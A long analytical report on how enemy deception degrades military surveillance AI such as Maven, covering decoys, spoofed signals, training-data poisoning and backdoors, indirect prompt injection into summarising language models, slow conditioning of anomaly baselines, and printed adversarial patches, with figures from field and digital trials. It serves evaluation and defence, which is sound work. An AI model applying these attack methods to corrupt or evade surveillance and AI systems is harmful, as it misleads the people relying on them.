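# Predictive AI in military surveillance: how it fails under enemy deception, and whether robust or deliberately indeterminate designs do better

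## What these models predict and what a deceiver wants from them

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting and interpreting information about an opponent. The information comes from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted radio traffic, documents and human reports, and armed forces now collect far more of it than their analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

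Armed forces have turned to predictive models to deal with this surplus. A predictive model is a trained system that infers from sensor data or reports what an object is, where it is, or what an opponent will do. Many of these predictions are about the present, as when a model labels a grey shape on a satellite image as a missile launcher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists several systems that use such models to support military decisions, usually about targets: Maven in the United States, Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and experiments in China. An opponent who knows that such a system is in use has a reason to feed it misleading signals.

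### From the sensor to the recommendation

Engineers often divide the work into levels of "data fusion", which means estimating the state of part of the world from many pieces of data. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, a NATO conference keynote by Steinberg, sets out the standard levels in order: signals, objects, situations, and then threats and outcomes. A further level manages the sensors.

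A drone's camera passes over a wood and records a small patch of pixels that differ from the trees around them. Software extracts edges, shapes and heat from the raw data. A detector then draws a box around the patch to mark that something is there, and a classifier attaches a label, say "missile launcher", with a score for the model's confidence. The usefulness of that output depends heavily on which labels are available. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described an early case in which Microsoft found the finer categories too hard and cut the list to two, people and vehicles. Some objects covered as few as three pixels. The algorithms have improved since then, as Manson also stressed, but the case shows that a model can score well, being right nearly every time it outputs "vehicle", and still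 be of little use to someone who has to tell a launcher from a lorry.

The system next compares the supposed launcher with other sources, perhaps a radar return and an intercepted transmission. *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that different sensors have different weaknesses, so a combination should hold up better than any one of them, both in bad natural conditions and against an adversary. At the situation level, software infers relations between objects, and from these it can infer objects that no sensor has recorded. In Steinberg's example, a fire-control radar and missile launchers are parts of an air-defence battery, so evidence for one part supports the presence of the rest. A deceiver can exploit this inference, because one convincing false radar may count as evidence for a whole battery that does not exist.

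The system next forecasts the threat. Steinberg adopts a definition of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Capability and opportunity usually leave physical traces, since a launcher has a known range and is a measurable distance from its possible targets. Intent leaves far fewer, and understanding it may take political and psychological evidence that cameras can't provide. The forecast of what the launcher's crew will do therefore rests on weaker evidence than the label on the launcher. Finally, the system recommends a unit that could strike or another pass by the drone, so a mistake made in the first few seconds can affect where the sensors are pointed next.

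The Maven Smart System does several of these jobs in one piece of software. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir became the main contractor. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite video with a yellow box, and a single map combines the data feeds, of which US Central Command had 179 in 2024. Large language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. People check the labels, and the system sends fire orders to artillery units only after a human approves them, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco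 note. Part of the CSIS account rests on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how well it works against an enemy.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, with the war in Iran in between. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Maven is attractive largely because it saves labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a US Army corps with Maven and roughly 20 people in its targeting cell could match a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. This also matters for deception, because with so few people handling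 the same flow of targets, each presumably has less time to question a label, and targeting depends more on the model being right.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an area contains 20 missile launchers and a model raises 25 alarms, 15 of them on real launchers. The other ten alarms are false positives, and the five launchers the model missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of alarms that are real targets, here 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that the model detects, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.

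An enemy can worsen either figure. Concealment makes the model miss something real, and a decoy makes it report something false. The table continues the invented count.

| Situation | Correct alarms | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 75% |
| Enemy conceals 5 launchers that the model had found | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
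| Enemy adds 15 decoys, and all of them raise alarms | 15 | 25 | 5 | 37.5% | 75% |

The decoys do not change recall, so anyone who watched only recall would see no effect. Press reports usually give "accuracy", which combines missed targets and false detections in one figure. A commander therefore cannot tell from the roughly 60 per cent that Military Times gives for Maven which error the system tends to make. The difference matters because a missed launcher can still fire, whereas a false detection may lead to a strike on whatever is really there.

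"Precision" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. A weapon's precision is how close it lands to its aim point, so a missile can land exactly on its coordinates even when the coordinates are wrong. "Precision-optimised" describes a model that developers tuned to give single, confident answers that score well on data gathered before the enemy reacted to the system. Once in use, such a model may have high or low precision in the counting sense. A model of the opposite design, which declines to answer whenever the evidence is poor, may have very high precision because it answers only the easy cases, but it will have lower recall.

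The timing of the data is the important part of that definition. Soldiers told Probasco that one of Maven's algorithms performed worse as the weather changed. They took the problem to the developers, who worked in 90-day cycles, and together they improved its performance across different conditions. An enemy, unlike the weather, might study the improved model and change its behavior again.

### The two aims of deception

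The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) is a public field manual for officers who plan deceptions, but it is also useful to their intended victims. Planners always aim to influence a decision, so that an enemy commander does something, or fails to do something, at a particular time and place. The enemy's ISR is normally a conduit to that commander and seldom the target. The manual uses the term "filter" for any point on the path that aggregates or synthesises information before it reaches the commander, and a model that fuses sensor data fits this description well. Fooling the model is therefore only a means, and the deception fails if the wrong label changes nobody's decision, however bad the error looks in a test.

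The manual divides deceptions into two types. One, ambiguity-increasing deception, presents the enemy with several plausible courses of action, in the hope that he will delay, spread his forces or do nothing. A deceiver can do this, for example, by overloading the enemy's sensors with false indicators. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), both then at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Military Deception* that AI would make this type much stronger. Image generators can already produce a picture that looks like an ordinary room but contains no recognisable object. Geist and Blumenthal suggested that an army might similarly use decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment to create a battlefield that neither software nor analysts could make sense of. This was a forecast, and they offered no trial of it.

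The other type is misleading deception, which the U.S. Army calls ambiguity-decreasing deception. It leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". It usually strengthens something he already believes, as when the Allies in 1944 encouraged the German expectation of a landing at the Pas-de-Calais. Sometimes the deceiver has to create the belief first. In 1942 German forces jammed British radars at the same time every day until the operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere, and three warships then escaped from Brest under cover of the jamming. According to the manual, misleading deception is the harder type to plan because it requires comprehensive knowledge of the enemy's processes and intelligence systems.

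Concealment and decoys can make an analyst either unsure or confidently wrong. A hundred crude decoys may leave the analyst unable to tell which objects are real, while three excellent ones placed where the analyst expected launchers may convince the analyst that the decoys are real launchers.

The two types call for different defences because misleading deception makes the victim more confident than the evidence justifies, while ambiguity-increasing deception makes him less certain. Against misleading deception, it helps to have a source that the enemy has not reached, a confidence score that accurately reflects the evidence, or a deliberate search for observations that contradict the current assessment. It also helps to keep the enemy ignorant of how the system works, since he needs that knowledge to plan. Most of these measures do little against ambiguity-increasing deception, because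 the victim is already in doubt, and a system that displays the doubt more accurately may cause the delay the deceiver wanted. The victim instead needs more collection on the few possibilities that matter most and a rule, set in advance, for when to act on incomplete evidence.

A defence against one type of deception can make the other more effective. If developers raise the confidence that a model must reach before it sounds an alarm, fewer decoys will trigger one, but more half-hidden launchers will go unreported and commanders will wait longer for an answer. If developers instead force the model to give a single answer every time, commanders won't have to wait, but a good decoy is more likely to fool the model. A claim that a design is "robust to deception" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which type.

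### Two meanings of indeterminacy

Some critics of precision-optimised models recommend "indeterminate" ones. The word covers two separate proposals.

Reported doubt is indeterminacy that the system shows to its own user, as a range, a set of candidate answers or a refusal to answer. Steinberg's scheme could support this because it attaches a probability to each unit of information and to the relations that the software infers between objects. An operator might then see that the shape in the wood is a launcher with probability 0.6, a lorry with 0.3 and a decoy with 0.1, where a precision-optimised display would show only "launcher".

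An indeterminate design can make a surveillance system's behaviour unpredictable to the enemy. Advocates of this approach would randomise where sensors look, when they look, or which rule turns a reading into an alarm. The approach is appealing because patterns give information away. The U.S. Army tells its own planners that repeated indicators give an enemy an operational profile, which he can use to identify a unit and predict its mission. Surveillance has patterns too, and an enemy who knows that a drone passes at noon will hide his launchers then.

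A system can have either property without the other. A drone may fly a random route but send back only single, confident labels, while a satellite on a published orbit may supply images to a model that gives the uncertainty of each label. Evidence that one proposal works is therefore not evidence that the other does. A buyer who hears that a system is "indeterminate" should ask whether this means that the enemy can't predict what it will do or that its output shows users how uncertain it is.

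### Three claims to test

The argument against precision-optimised surveillance models combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The models are brittle under deception.* A modest effort by the enemy costs them a large share of their precision or recall. To test this, one compares the same model with and without deception, and then asks whether the losses also appear in war.
2. *Optimising for precision makes them more brittle.* This needs a comparison between models that are alike except in how their developers tuned them. A heavy loss in one precision-optimised model is not enough, because other models, and human analysts, might have lost just as much.
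3. *Robust or indeterminate designs do better.* Here the enemy in the test must know about the new design and have a chance to adapt to it, and the result must count what the design costs in delay and in ordinary performance.

The two claims need separate evidence, because a remedy may work even if optimisation did not cause the problem, and showing that optimisation is at fault would not show that any available remedy is worth adopting. A well-known American case shows how easily the claims are confused. In 2021, according to Military Times, an Air Force general disclosed that an experimental targeting model had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Although this resembles the failure that critics expect of a precision-optimised model, the general said the model had been trained on the wrong data, and the article mentions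 no enemy trying to deceive it.

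## Listing the ways an enemy can mislead the model

To work out what an enemy could add to failures like that of the Air Force model, an evaluator needs a list of the points where the enemy can interfere. A surveillance system has five: the physical scene in front of its sensors, the signals its receivers pick up, the data its developers use to train its models, the text its language models summarise, and the regular behaviour from which a forecasting model learns what is normal. At each point, the evaluator should ask what knowledge, access and money the enemy would need, whether the deception would also fool a person, and what signs it would leave.

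*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the kinds of attack and sorts them mainly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the enemy interferes earlier, with the training data or the model itself. Prompt injection works on language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. It is "direct" when the attacker is the model's own user and "indirect" when an outsider plants the text in something the model will later process. The indirect form matters more here because an enemy is rarely the model's user.

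The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its training data and design, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A customer of a cloud service can easily submit that many, but an enemy army can't normally send pictures to a targeting system and get labels back. It has to practise on a substitute model or watch which of its vehicles draw fire.

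### The physical scene

An enemy can change what a camera records without touching the defender's computers, because the scene is on his own ground. To build a useful decoy, he has to know which sensors will pass over and how a real launcher looks to them, but he doesn't need to know anything about the model. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, 2025) lists Chinese firms that advertise inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors at once. The advertisements don't prove that the products work, but they do mean that an enemy can buy such equipment without developing it himself.

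A good decoy may well fool an analyst as well as the model, since both look at the same picture. It is more likely to be detected when a different kind of sensor finds no engine heat, or when the supposed launcher moves without leaving tracks.

To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker calculates a design that makes a model misread an object, then prints or paints it. A person who looks at the object usually still recognises it. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on road signs. Vassilev and colleagues explain that detectors, which have to find an object as well as name it, are harder to fool than classifiers because the pattern must work at several scales and survive changes of distance, angle and light. The paint is cheap, but designing the pattern takes knowledge that is hard to get. An analyst should be able to spot a disguised launcher at a glance, but the pattern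 keeps the model from raising an alarm, so nobody may look at the image.

Real attackers have often used cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A man in New Jersey got past a face-recognition service with wigs. Criminals can try again after every failure and have little reason to use mathematical methods, so they are only loosely comparable to armies. Still, a test limited to calculated patterns would omit the methods an enemy will probably try first.

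### Emitted signals

An enemy can also transmit false radar and radio signals for the defender's receivers to pick up, which requires no access to the defender's network. This takes specialised electronics and more knowledge than building a decoy, because a false radar signal must resemble those that the defender's software associates with a real radar. Singer and Graham name a Chinese supplier of false-target generators and of simulators that play back hostile radar and radio signals.

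Such a signal can fool people as easily as software, since an analyst sees only a reading or a symbol on a map. A drone sent to the source would expose the trick by finding nothing there, so a careful enemy will put a decoy beside the transmitter. The pair is especially useful against fusion software that infers the presence of a whole battery from its radar. According to Chinascope's summary of a January 2026 *People's Daily* article on AI in electronic warfare, the intended result is that opponents waste their fire on decoys while the real forces exploit gaps in the defence.

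An enemy can also flood the spectrum with noise. The victim will notice this at once but will not know what the noise is hiding. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025) adds that poisoned data could make a sonar classifier confuse friendly and hostile ships, and that false noise could lure underwater vehicles off course. Both applications are plausible, but Arif reports no trial of either.

### Training data

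Poisoning takes several forms. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes its answer on a few chosen objects. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, so the enemy must corrupt the training data and later place the trigger in front of the sensor.

Poisoning may take only a tiny quantity of bad data, but the attacker has to get it into the training set. Slides by Vassilev on generative models put the amount needed to induce failures at about 0.001 per cent of the data. Vassilev and colleagues still call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. If developers train a model on text from the open web, an attacker may only have to buy a lapsed domain that a public dataset still links to. Poisoning a closed archive of military imagery would normally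 take an insider, an intruder or a compromised supplier.

One important exception is what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control how the defender labels them, as when criminals submit malicious files to a shared security service. An army whose vehicles appear in satellite pictures is in a similar position, because it can't edit the archive but can decide what the satellite photographs. If it displays launchers with false superstructures for a year, the defender's analysts may label them in good faith and the developers may train the model on those images.

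An enemy can also mislead forecasting models before a war begins. Simpson (2020), in *Operations in deception*, an essay in an Australian defence journal, points out that developers must train these models partly on simulations because nobody has real data on wars that have not happened. The simulations reflect what intelligence officers believe about the enemy, so an opponent who shapes those beliefs through ordinary strategic deception gets the defender to poison his own training data. Simpson expects the advantage to fade once fighting starts and the system adjusts, though it may matter most in the first days.

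Availability poisoning is usually noticeable because it lowers precision, recall and other standard scores. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to notice. The model still gets nearly everything right, so its average scores barely change, and an analyst may have no reason to suspect the training data until someone traces a cluster of errors back to it.

### Text that language models summarise

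An enemy can plant a false report, whose content misleads the language model, or a hidden instruction, which changes what the model does with other documents. A false report may fool a human reader just as well, but a hidden instruction usually won't, because the attacker can put it in a part of the document that people never see. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which planted instructions produced wrong summaries or suppressed certain sources.

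An enemy who wants to mislead a system through public sources needs little more than a website and a guess at what the system collects. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested web-searching AI agents against fabricated pages that sounded authoritative. The agents gave the answer the attacker wanted for about 80 per cent of queries in controlled tests, and for nearly one in four when the fabricated pages were placed among more than 100,000 clean documents. The tests were civilian, but an analyst who uses an agent to search open sources is exposed to the same kind of page.

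*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a military test. In the system it describes, a language model directs drones and ground robots that guard a set of gates. Before each decision, software retrieves the three most relevant rules from a store of 60 and passes them to the model. When the team added one false rule, the software retrieved it for 17 of 20 operator commands. When they added five, false rules took up an average of 2.65 of the three places.

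These figures describe a favourable case for the attacker, who could write to the store and knew which software ranked the rules. Solanki and colleagues also counted a mission as a failure whenever a false rule reached the model. They claim that reaching the model is enough to corrupt mission decisions, but they did not measure how often the model would have acted on the rule. And the system follows standing orders rather than analysing intelligence. The detection results are more useful. Several ordinary anomaly detectors missed many of the false rules. The team's own detector let none through, but it relies on every genuine rule belonging to one of three fixed categories, and intelligence reports are not organised that way.

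American agencies are concerned enough about poisoning attacks to fund research on them. The intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), and the Army Research Laboratory supported *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for targeted poisoning. Officials in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* also express concern. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium that the government was working to protect its data sets from attacks by AI agents. None of this is a field test, and it remains unknown how often planted text would change the conclusion of a working intelligence cell with its own sources and reviewers.

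### Conditioning a forecast

Object detectors identify objects, but threat forecasting models often have to detect whether today's activity is unusual compared with what they have learned to treat as normal. An enemy can therefore deceive a forecasting model even when its data on his launchers is real, correctly labelled and accurately counted, by repeating a pattern of activity until the model treats it as normal and then breaking that pattern.

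Suppose a model counts the launchers that leave a garrison each night and raises an alarm when the number exceeds the average of the previous 30 nights by more than three. At first two launchers leave each night, so six would trigger an alarm. The opponent then begins nightly exercises with four launchers, which raises no alarm. After a month the average is four, and it takes eight to trigger an alarm. He sends out six a night for the next month and eight a night for the month after that, by which time it takes twelve. One night eleven launchers leave, and instead of returning at dawn they drive to firing positions. The model raises no alarm, although six launchers would have triggered one three months earlier.

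The opponent in this example did not need to know the exact threshold, because he moved slowly enough to stay below any likely one. He also did not need access to the model. The approach took fuel, crew time and patience, but it provided some useful training. Cross-checking the sensors would not have helped the defender, since every sensor reading was accurate. The trick would probably have fooled people as well, since British radar operators in 1942 got used to daily jamming without any software involved. Only someone who compared the current average with last year's would have noticed it.

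Simpson describes this method for surveillance systems that learn continuously from live data. He compares it to "slow attacks" on computer networks, in which an intruder increases his presence so gradually that the security software accepts it. He also describes a variant that requires espionage. If an enemy's model treats a jump in Australian transport flights as a sign of attack, and Australia learns the threshold, it can keep its flights just below that level. This works even if the model never updates.

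The nearest technical parallel in the taxonomy concerns industrial plants. Operators often retrain their attack detectors on fresh data because normal readings drift as a plant runs. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector later misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues class this as poisoning. They also note that the real poisoning incidents they list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, involved models that kept updating after release. A defender could stop updating the baseline, but then every non-deceptive change in the enemy's routine would raise false alarms. Simpson offers an argument but no experiment, so evidence that conditioning works against military forecasts has to come from cases such as the October 2023 attack on Israel.

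### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

Chinese military writers classify attacks on an enemy's AI by target. Singer and Graham report that in May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that hitting all three at once was the most reliable way to "break intelligence". An earlier CNA study, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found that Chinese writers stressed the importance of the same three things to their own use of AI.

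Attacks on data include junk inputs, corrupted training examples, and coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat or engine-vibration signature of another. This category covers both poisoning and much of what NIST would call evasion. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit a model's weaknesses. PLA analysts also recommend manoeuvring unexpectedly, so that the patterns enemy systems have learned no longer apply. Attacks on computing power range from missile and cyber strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that use up processing capacity. NIST's taxonomy has a category for inputs that exhaust a model's resources, but it leaves conventional cyberattacks to other frameworks. An evaluator who works only from NIST's list could therefore overlook the possibility that the enemy may cut the link between drone and model.

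It is less clear how much of this the PLA can do, because Singer and Graham's account is secondary and much of it concerns articles, studies and product catalogues. They do cite some practice, including an exercise with decoy guns and a drone regiment that added "real and fake targets" to its drills in 2023. *PLA Daily* also warned in April 2025 that the PLA's own commanders could become dependent on the technology, and recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice.

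### A threat table for one system

A hypothetical system looks for missile launchers. Drones and satellites supply images to a detector, which the developers retrain every three months, partly on new pictures of the enemy's vehicles. Receivers detect radar and radio signals. A language model summarises agents' reports and local news, and a forecasting model counts nightly departures from known garrisons.

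Decoys, false signals and conditioning deserve attention first, because the enemy can use them from his own territory. Poisoning and planted text are easier for him than they may seem, because he stages or publishes much of the system's data himself. The entries below are judgements about this invented case, and a real evaluator would replace them with what is known about a particular enemy.

| Entry point and NIST class | What the enemy does | What he must know | Access and money | Fools people too? | How it would show |
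|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene: decoys (evasion) | Places inflatable launchers where the defender expects real ones | Which sensors pass over, and how launchers look to them | His own ground; commercial products | Often | Another sensor finds no heat, tracks or radio traffic |
| Physical scene: patterns (evasion) | Paints real launchers so that the detector misses them | The model, or a close substitute | His own ground; cheap paint, costly expertise | Seldom | Spot checks find launchers in images that raised no alarm |
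| Emitted signals (evasion) | Imitates a battery's radar | Which signals the receivers look for | A transmitter in range; specialised electronics | Yes | Images of the source show no vehicle |
| Training data (poisoning) | Displays altered launchers for months, or has an insider corrupt the archive | That developers retrain on such images | None for the display; an insider or supplier for the archive | Yes for the display; seldom for a backdoor | Overall scores hold, but errors cluster on one type of vehicle |
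| Text (planted falsehood or indirect prompt injection) | Publishes false sightings, or hides instructions in a document | Which sources the system collects | Little for public sources; an intruder or insider for classified ones | Yes for a false sighting; seldom for a hidden instruction | Claims in the summary trace back to one new source, or to none |
| Pattern of behaviour (closest to poisoning) | Raises nightly departures slowly, then disperses for real | Roughly what the model counts | No access; months of fuel and crew time | Yes | The average climbs steadily above last year's |

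## Measuring how much accuracy an attack costs

To measure how much an attack method reduces a model's accuracy, a tester runs the model on ordinary data and on data that an attacker has altered, then compares the two scores. The first score is the clean accuracy, and the second is the accuracy under attack. Engineers call the second score robust accuracy when the tester has limited what the attacker may alter.

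Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 parked lorries in clean images, but only 60 of those 80 once each has a printed pattern on its roof. The pattern's apparent success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. The 20 lorries that the detector missed in the clean images don't count, because the pattern didn't cause those misses. The tester then replaces the pattern with a plain sheet of the same size, and the detector misses 10 of the 80. Covering part of the roof therefore accounts for half of the apparent effect, and the calculated pattern added the other 12.5 percentage points. A commander needs the 25 per cent figure to judge how well the lorries are hidden, while a developer needs the 12.5 points to judge whether the pattern exploits a weakness in the model that a plain sheet does not.

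Studies of detectors usually report mean average precision instead of a simple count. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object closely enough. The tester averages precision over all levels of recall, then over all types of object. The score falls when the model misses vehicles, raises false alarms or draws boxes in the wrong place, so the score alone does not show which error caused the drop.

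The tester must also decide what the attacker may know and change. A digital attack edits the pixels after the camera records them, which in war would require access to the defender's network. A physical attack changes the scene itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say that an attack is a realistic worry only if no simpler method would work. An attacker could print a pattern to defeat a stop-sign detector, but throwing a plastic sheet over the sign would be simpler.

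If the model has a defence, the attack must be adaptive, meaning designed to beat that defence. Developers who rerun the old attack after adding a defence learn only that that attack no longer works, and an enemy would soon stop using it.

Weak attacks can make even an undefended model look robust. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tried to defeat an image model called UPerNet-Swin-T with a decal on vehicle roofs. The model failed on 0.5 per cent of the vehicles, against 0.3 per cent with an ordinary decal. The software that calculated the decal had malfunctioned, making the decal less effective as the calculation went on, so the low rate was not evidence that the model's design made it immune. After the team rewrote the attack, the model failed on 5.9 per cent. That is still low, but a buyer shown a low failure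 rate should ask how hard the testers tried to make the model fail.

### What knowledge of the model is worth

In 2022 the RAND Corporation published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense. They imagined one side searching for a valuable vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted communications while the other side tried to hide it. The models they attacked are old by now, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the study is still useful because they examined the same question for three kinds of sensor.

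Zhang and colleagues began with a small model that sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. For each pixel, the attack calculated which change would increase the model's error, then shifted the pixel slightly in that direction. An attacker without a copy of the model made these calculations on a substitute he had trained. The researchers repeated the attack with five levels of attacker knowledge.

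| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy therefore preserved at most ten percentage points of accuracy. Even the uninformed attacker left the model of little use, since guessing among ten categories would be right about 10 per cent of the time. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

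Secrecy could still matter a good deal for a targeting system. The attacker in the experiment could alter every pixel of every picture, which no army can do to an enemy's drone video. Zhang and colleagues also suspected the pictures were so uniform that any substitute would closely resemble the original. A classified archive of radar images is much harder to imitate. They advised the Pentagon to repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

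### Printed patches in the desert

For the outdoor test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches cut detection to almost nothing when overlaid digitally on the images used to train the detectors. Outdoors, the patches interfered with the detectors at about 100 feet but stopped working above that, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

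Even at 100 feet the effect was modest. In the published examples, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. A similar error would make one launcher appear as two on a map, but would not hide it. Hartnett and colleagues, in a technical paper that appears to describe the same trial, report no frames in which a patch worked as intended. This discrepancy may arise partly because they looked for false detections on the patch and missing objects around it, whereas the main report also counted a badly placed box. Either way, describing the patches as "effective up to 100 feet" would overstate the result.

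In the digital tests, one detector was trained to find Humvees in drone pictures. A large patch cut its mean average precision from 71 to 2 per cent, but its average recall fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. The detector still drew boxes on most of the Humvees, but it also drew so many false boxes, with such high confidence, that the real ones ranked low. A second detector, trained on cars seen from aircraft, did lose its targets when the large patch was used, and its average recall fell from 62 to 1 per cent. A study that reported only mean average precision would have presented both results as successful concealment, although the first is closer to a decoy.

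Hartnett and colleagues checked that a programming error had not caused the outdoor failure. Patches photographed close up with a phone produced false detections, and so did a patch pasted digitally into a desert picture. The failure was probably due to scale. In one example, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect completely, and the change in the outdoor trial was far larger. One patch was designed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so its 160-pixel width corresponded to 48 metres. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, which is 40 times smaller. They had prepared this patch only for scales between half and double its size.

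The desert patches were poorly matched to the camera that filmed them, which weakens the study's general conclusion that patches pose little threat to overhead detectors. An army with its own drone could avoid the mismatch by photographing its vehicles from the expected height and fitting the patch pattern to those pictures.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already run a similar test in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They took overhead pictures of a side street and a car park, calculated patches for each place at roughly their true size, and laid the prints on the roofs of three cars. Each print was about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, smaller than the largest desert patches. Woo and Lee (2026), who reprint the results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that the camera was about 40 metres up at the street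 and 60 metres up at the car park. Both heights are above 100 feet, yet the detector's average confidence that it saw a car fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car and the light. The 100-foot limit therefore applies to particular patches and a particular camera, and does not establish a safe height for drones.

Du and colleagues' test favoured the attacker, who had a full copy of the detector and had practised in the same street and car park. The outdoor comparison was with bare cars, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the calculated pattern and how much from covering the roof with paper. The effect of covering can be large. In the digital version of the car-park test, a random pattern cut the confidence score by 51 per cent. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the system's alarm threshold.

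### Patches, decals and camouflage in 2026

The new evidence in Woo and Lee is digital. They attacked the same type of detector and lowered its mean average precision from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11, depending on where they placed the patches and how they calculated them. They attribute the drop mainly to the calculated patterns, but a random roof patch of the same size lowered the score to 20 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the loss from the roof patch came from covering the roof. The paper's outdoor scores and number of video frames match those of Du and colleagues, whom the results table cites, so they should not count as a second field test.

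Shrestha and colleagues were more careful about controls. They built a synthetic city in a graphics engine and rendered vehicles as a drone would see them from 19 to 63 metres up. They then computed a pattern for a two-metre roof decal, using only colours that their printer could reproduce, and tested it on 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used to design it. They compared every result with that of an ordinary decal of the same size.

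The outcome depended heavily on the type of model. Segmentation models label every pixel, and they failed on a vehicle when the pixels labelled as vehicle no longer matched its real outline closely enough, so an analyst might still see a fragment. DeepLabv3 failed on 77 per cent of the vehicles it had previously found, against 17 per cent with the ordinary decal. It was an outlier among the segmentation models that choose from a fixed list of labels, as the other five failed on between 2 and 19 per cent. The four detectors, which draw boxes as Maven does, failed on only 3 to 5 per cent. The ordinary decal accounted for much of that, and the calculated pattern added less than two percentage points on any detector.

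Camera height had a large effect even where the attack worked. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 failed on 69 per cent of vehicles viewed from almost directly above at 19 to 30 metres. The failure rate was 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50, and 4 per cent above that. The rate also fell as the camera moved to the side, from 29 per cent within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only three test vehicles.

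The team then printed the decal, fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. Of the 24 pairs of pictures, 21 fell within the simulated range, and the decal succeeded in none of them. This is limited evidence of safety. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, the highest success rate still plausible at the 95 per cent level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 21 trials that is 13.3 per cent, the bound that Shrestha and colleagues report, which does not rule out the 12.1 per cent they cite from simulation. But the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from one position tend to succeed or fail together, *n* is nearer to seven and the bound rises to about 35 per cent. The published captures also show the output of RetinaNet, a detector that the decal had barely affected in simulation, so the test provides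 little evidence about segmentation models.

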